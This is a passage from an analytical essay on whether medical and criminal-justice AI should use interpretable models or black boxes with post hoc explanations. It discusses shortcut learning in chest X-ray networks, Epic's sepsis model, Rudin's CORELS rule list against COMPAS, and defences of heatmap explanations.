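An explanation helped reveal the problem. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech describes making heatmaps, a form of post hoc explanation that colours the parts of an image that raised or lowered the prediction. In one X-ray of an enlarged heart, the heatmap highlighted both the heart and the PORTABLE label. In a pneumonia case, it marked the most suspicious part of the lung as evidence *against* pneumonia, and the strongest evidence for it came from the bottom edge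 of the image. Rudin is right that an explanation could reveal the word, but Zech had already used one.

The heatmaps missed other cues. One network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department ones with 100% accuracy, and Zech and colleagues worked out how only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. In NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty, so there was often no single region for a heatmap to highlight. Heatmaps can also misrepresent how a model works, since two methods applied to the same network and scan may highlight different organs.

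Even an accurate heatmap doesn't show how much a model's performance depends on a cue. Zech and colleagues needed the outside test and the experiment with pneumonia rates to find that out.

### Confounders that are the same everywhere

External validation finds a confounder only if the confounder differs between hospitals. Doctors everywhere use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so a model that associates portable X-rays with pneumonia may do well at a new hospital too. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a drain in the chest, so a model that learns to detect drains may pass tests at many hospitals and then miss an untreated pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

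Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on chest X-rays selected so that a drain appeared in 75% of the images with a pneumothorax and 25% of the images without a pneumothorax. On test images where the drain and the pneumothorax were both present or both absent, the network's AUC was 0.995. On images with only one of them, its AUC was 0.226, much worse than guessing, because it usually ranked people who had a drain but no pneumothorax above people with an untreated pneumothorax.

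They trace the fault to the cause Zech's experiment isolated, a difference in disease rates between groups. Suppose that in the training data, 75% of people with a drain have a pneumothorax, as do 25% of people without a drain. A score of 0.75 for someone with a drain then reflects only the drain, while a score of 0.5 for someone without a drain means that the rest of the image tripled the odds of disease. Adjusting both groups to a 50% rate changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.75, which reverses their order. Such a correction raised the AUC on the difficult images from 0.226 to 0.73 and lowered it to 0.73 on the easy ones. The network had evidently learned some real signs of disease but gave the drain more weight. In practice, the correction requires someone to suspect drains in the first place and then record whether each new patient has one.

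Foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large image collections and then adapt to particular tasks, have the same weakness. The two that Kina and Petersen tested did better than the ordinary network but still relied on the drain. In pathology, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found the medical centre easier to predict from their internal representations than the tissue source or cancer type. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, other images from the same centre were often the cause. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 models in which none was fully robust, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also found none that was robust throughout.

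However, a model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information for diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one pathology model's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Without the experiment on pneumonia rates, the 99.9% recognition rate in Zech's study would therefore have been weak evidence that models used the hospital to diagnose.

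### London's case for testing first

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, proof of accuracy should come before explanations. Like Pande, whom he does not mention, he thinks doctors' decisions are often opaque. He makes Berjon's point about drugs, with aspirin as the example, and adds that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. If an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one, London argues, choosing the readable one leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He wants regulators to approve each model for a specific task after prospective trials against standard care, much as Berjon proposed.

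London thinks critics misread the asthma case. In his view, the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than that. The mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without treatment. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana agrees that the model is correct for actuarial uses, such as health insurance, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

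The remaining disagreement is about how to detect the mistake. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal it, because asthmatic patients there would have received the same intensive care. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could reveal it, but only by sending asthmatic patients home. Someone who read the rule could object before any patient was at risk. London's requirement that each use be validated separately would prevent hospitals from relying on the model for admissions without testing it for that purpose, but the trial's designers would still have good reason to read the model first.

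Dataset shift is the other difficulty for London, because a test shows accuracy only under the conditions of that test, and a hospital can change those conditions by buying a new scanner. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, looked at six models with both internal and external tests, and all six did somewhat worse on external data. London anticipates this problem and asks developers to test on several datasets that reflect real variation, find out where accuracy breaks down, and keep checking after deployment. His position can accommodate dataset shift, but it commits hospitals to testing models for as long as they use them.

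### A sepsis alarm in use

Hospitals do not always test a model before adopting it. The software company Epic sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* appeared in 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

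The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its predictions over the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. As in the asthma example, the data recorded patients' care as well as their disease, and the researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

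This model was a black box only because Epic kept it secret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of logistic regression that used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have guessed that the warning would often come too late, which supports Rudin's view that secrecy hides errors. But Epic's developers had the list of inputs all along, so errors can remain even in a readable model if the people who can read it miss the problem or accept it.

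The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a large set of decision trees. It is harder to interpret than the first, but hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted just the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remained common. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many patients the model could have caught.

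## Rudin's case for models that are interpretable from the start

Defenders of black boxes usually argue that understandable models are less accurate, a claim researchers call the *accuracy-interpretability trade-off*. Rudin, of Duke University, calls this a myth in the same paper in which she criticised Zech's X-ray network. She circulated the paper in 2018, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in May 2019. She criticises researchers who assume they need a black box and then train a second model to explain it, and she does not cite Pande.

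Pande and Rudin both want people to be able to question AI systems. Pande trusts tools that inspect a black box after it is built, whereas Rudin opposes using a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model would be equally accurate. She partly agrees with him about human judgment. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) call the human decision maker a black box too, and think judges who decide without data are more biased and less consistent than risk scores. They see this as a reason to make the score readable. A judge who wants to allow for something outside the database, such as a drug treatment programme, has to know how much weight the score already gives to age and criminal record.

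### Why Rudin distrusts explanations

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything a black box computed, it would be equal to the black box, and no one would need the original. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that if users can't tell when the explanation is wrong, they can trust neither it nor the black box.

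The 90% example makes the problem look easier than it is, because a user can check whether the two models give the same output for any patient by running both. It is much harder to find out whether they reached the output in the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most such tools use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. A second model could therefore imitate one fairly well by predicting arrest for black people. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was mistaken in 2016 when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

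Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, have a different fault. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

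"Must be wrong" is still too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. Rudin's own appendix describes a lender's model that refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions. Showing a refused applicant just the condition she met gives her a short, completely faithful reason, but the lender can do this only because the model consists of readable conditions.

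### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's alternative is to make simplicity part of what the computer optimises. For a list of if-then rules, it looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong} \; + \; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, the program will accept one percentage point more training error to remove a rule, and will add one only if that corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

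There are far too many possible lists to try them all. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm, CORELS, that builds lists one rule at a time and abandons those that cannot beat the best list found so far. Suppose that list has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.37. A partial list of five rules that has already misclassified 33% of the cases will total at least 0.38, because later rules apply only to people whom the first five did not cover. CORELS can discard it along with every longer list that begins the same way. Once it has ruled out every other list, it has proved that no list built from the available conditions does better on the training data.

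On records from Broward County, Florida, it found this list in under a minute:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

| | CORELS list | COMPAS |
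|---|---|---|
| Information collected | Age, sex, prior offences | More than 130 items |
| Calculation | The three rules above | Trade secret |
| Cost | Free | Software licence |
| Average accuracy on test data | 66.5% | 66.0% |

Both are wrong about one person in three. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are unsuitable for making policy, partly because they ignore the different costs of jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the list either, but they value it because people can criticise it. Anyone can see, for instance, that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age.

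COMPAS is a slightly awkward comparison for Rudin's case, because experts designed it by hand and she thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that courts don't need a secret model, but weaker evidence that they don't need a complicated one. Angelino and colleagues also matched random forests, which are a better test of complexity because they combine the votes of many decision trees.

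Rudin also objects that officials have to enter all those items by hand. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

In slides from a talk, Rudin (2021) uses 137 items and gets a 75% chance of at least one error. But most of these errors would not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that the score for violent reoffending depends on at most 26 of the 137 items, which lowers the figure to 23%. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the other items record people's needs. If each input were a single entry, the figure would be 6%, although some may combine several answers. The three facts in the CORELS list give 3%, so Rudin is right that shorter forms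 are safer, but 73% is far too high an estimate of the danger from COMPAS.

*No silver bullet* (2023) argues that people who read explanations off decision trees and rule lists often include conditions that make no difference. This can happen even with a short list. In the three-rule list, every rule predicts arrest, so anyone with more than three prior offences gets that prediction at any age. But a 30-year-old man with five offences reaches the third rule only because the first two did not apply to him, so his age can seem to be part of the reason. A person can work out the actual reason with three rules but might need a program to do it with thirty. Such a program can compute the reason exactly, which is an advantage over explaining a neural network by approximation.

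### Evidence from tables of data

In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart that had no units on its axes and no data behind it. In her slides, Rudin calls the chart "phony baloney". She had seen the opposite effect while helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models and finding and correcting errors in the data, and in the end its most accurate models were sparse.

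Interpretable models had a more public test in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to produce an explainable model of who would default on a loan. A team that included Rudin submitted a model that people could follow from beginning to end, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). It sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency, adds up points within each group to estimate the risk of default, and combines the ten estimates into a final probability. The designers could also require the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as a feature increased, so that a better record never counted against a borrower. The model was as accurate as neural networks and other common methods, and according to Rudin it won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize.

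Chen and colleagues were not surprised, because all 23 features already meant something to a lender. Most algorithms perform about equally well once people have turned raw information into meaningful features. The contest therefore provides strong evidence about that kind of data but almost none about photographs.

A Swedish study from August 2026, *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* by Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues, tests the claim on medical records. It used national registers covering 3.5 million adults aged 50 or over, 142,327 of whom broke a hip during follow-up. It compared deep learning with Cox regression, a standard statistical method from the 1970s, on about 354,000 people not included in training. For fractures within a year, deep learning had an AUC of 0.89 with 2,500 predictors and 0.88 with 35, while Cox regression had an AUC of 0.87.

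A Cox model starts from a baseline risk $h_0(t)$ at time $t$ and multiplies it by a fixed factor for each predictor:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k}$$

If $b_1$ is 0.7, for example, raising $x_1$ by one roughly doubles the risk. Axelsson and colleagues built one version with 35 predictors and another with 400, and they do not describe either as interpretable. The smaller one is probably interpretable in Rudin's terms, because a doctor could read its 35 weights and question any that looked odd. But she also measures interpretability by sparsity, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and nobody could follow how 400 weights combine. The result supports her claim that complexity adds little on data like these, but it is less clear that it gives doctors a model they can understand.

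Axelsson and colleagues also used a complicated model to help build the simple ones. They began with 139,980 variables and chose the most useful with both Cox regression and XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees. Rudin would not object to this, because she accepts black boxes as research aids. None of these models has been externally validated yet, so the ranking could change in another country.

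### Why accurate simple models might be common

Rudin explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model whose accuracy is close to that of the best one, say within 5%. Limited data cannot single out one correct model, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. As support, Rudin notes that very different algorithms often score about the same on one dataset.

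This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. For some problems, the set may be small or contain no model that a person could follow. Finding an interpretable model in the set can also be very hard computationally, as it was for CORELS. The definition also allows some loss of accuracy. If the margin is five percentage points, an interpretable model in the set could misdiagnose five more patients in every hundred than the best black box, and a hospital might reasonably call that a trade-off.

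### Images and language

The Rashomon argument is weaker for images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a model has to construct its own features, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage here. She still thinks people can make deep networks interpretable without losing accuracy. Rudin and Carlson make the strongest version of this claim in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), where they write that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks.

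Rudin's main evidence is a network her group designed to classify images the way a birdwatcher might explain an identification. During training, it selects parts of the images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to identify the species. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, so they are not a post hoc explanation. According to Rudin, such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her group derived them from.

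That result is impressive, but it only compares the network with the same network before the change, and another black box might beat both. The network is also only partly interpretable. A user can see that it matched the bird's throat to a prototype, but ordinary deep-learning layers still determine what counts as similar. It might match the corners of two X-rays because both contain the word "portable". A radiologist would notice that, but she would have more trouble detecting that a match in the right part of the lung depended on the scanner's contrast.

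Rudin's claim is even harder to defend for language. Her examples all sort cases into categories or score them, and none writes an answer, as Google's AMIE does when it recommends a treatment. The fixed format of AMIE's output doesn't constrain the calculation behind it. In genetics, *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) raises a similar objection to Rudin's position, arguing that many interesting problems are beyond the kind of model she favours. That may be true, but the cases where it matters have to be settled one at a time, by building the best interpretable model and comparing its performance with that of a black box.

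### What Rudin would require

Rudin suggests two rules that would make organisations check how well interpretable models perform. The stronger rule would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She compares selling a black box in that situation to false advertising. The weaker rule would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

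Rudin thinks the market won't solve this, because a company can't charge much for three rules that fit on an index card. The company also may not suffer when its model fails. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the firm BreezoMeter. Its proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. She admits that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on useful problems.

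In the Swedish study, Axelsson and colleagues propose a tool that uses deep learning. The stronger rule would forbid it if a model with an AUC of 0.87 performs "equally well" as one with 0.88 or 0.89, but Rudin does not settle whether it does. The study already satisfies the weaker rule because it reports the Cox results. The weaker rule is easier to apply but also easier to evade. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own methods carefully and their rivals' badly, and a company selling a black box would have the same temptation. She expects the fear of criticism to restrain the company, but that would work only if outsiders could get the data and repeat the comparison.

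Rudin considers the GDPR too weak because it does not clearly require an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Even after the EU court's 2025 ruling, an organisation can comply with the regulation while still using a black box model.

### Defences of black boxes and of explanations

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm published a short defence of black boxes in April 2019. She makes Pande's point about the opacity of human judgment, though she was not responding to him or to Rudin. Holm would use a black box when mistakes do little harm, when it gives the best results, or when it might suggest new research. As an example of the last, a network trained on retinal images could distinguish men's eyes from women's, which no one had known was possible, and researchers then set out to learn why.

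Little of this conflicts with Rudin, who is concerned with high-stakes decisions and accepts black boxes in research. Even her stronger rule would allow a black box that gave the best results. Rudin and Holm differ over how often that happens, and Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Holm's medical example is software that helps radiologists detect cancer. It shows that radiologists do better with a black box than without one, but it doesn't show that they would do worse with an interpretable model.

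*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) answers Rudin and other critics. It concedes that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that doctors can still benefit from them. In one experiment it cites, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI came with heatmaps than when it gave only its prediction. With heatmaps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. The paper also makes a version of the double-standard argument, pointing out that human experts' explanations are often biased or inaccurate too.

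The lung experiment is a good answer to the claim that unfaithful explanations must be useless. If a heatmap draws a radiologist's eye to a lesion she had overlooked, it has helped her even if the network was responding to something else. The experiment is a weaker answer to Rudin, because nobody in the comparison used an interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues also report other studies in which explanations made people rely too much on software or made the team of person and machine perform worse. Explanations can also fail to reveal that a model depends on a spurious correlation, and one study found that they can look reassuring even for an untrained model.

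Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these risks, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's. That would help a doctor who agrees with the AI too readily, but it would not help her notice that the model had learned to recognise the hospital, since the model could agree with her correct reading of the scan for the wrong reason.
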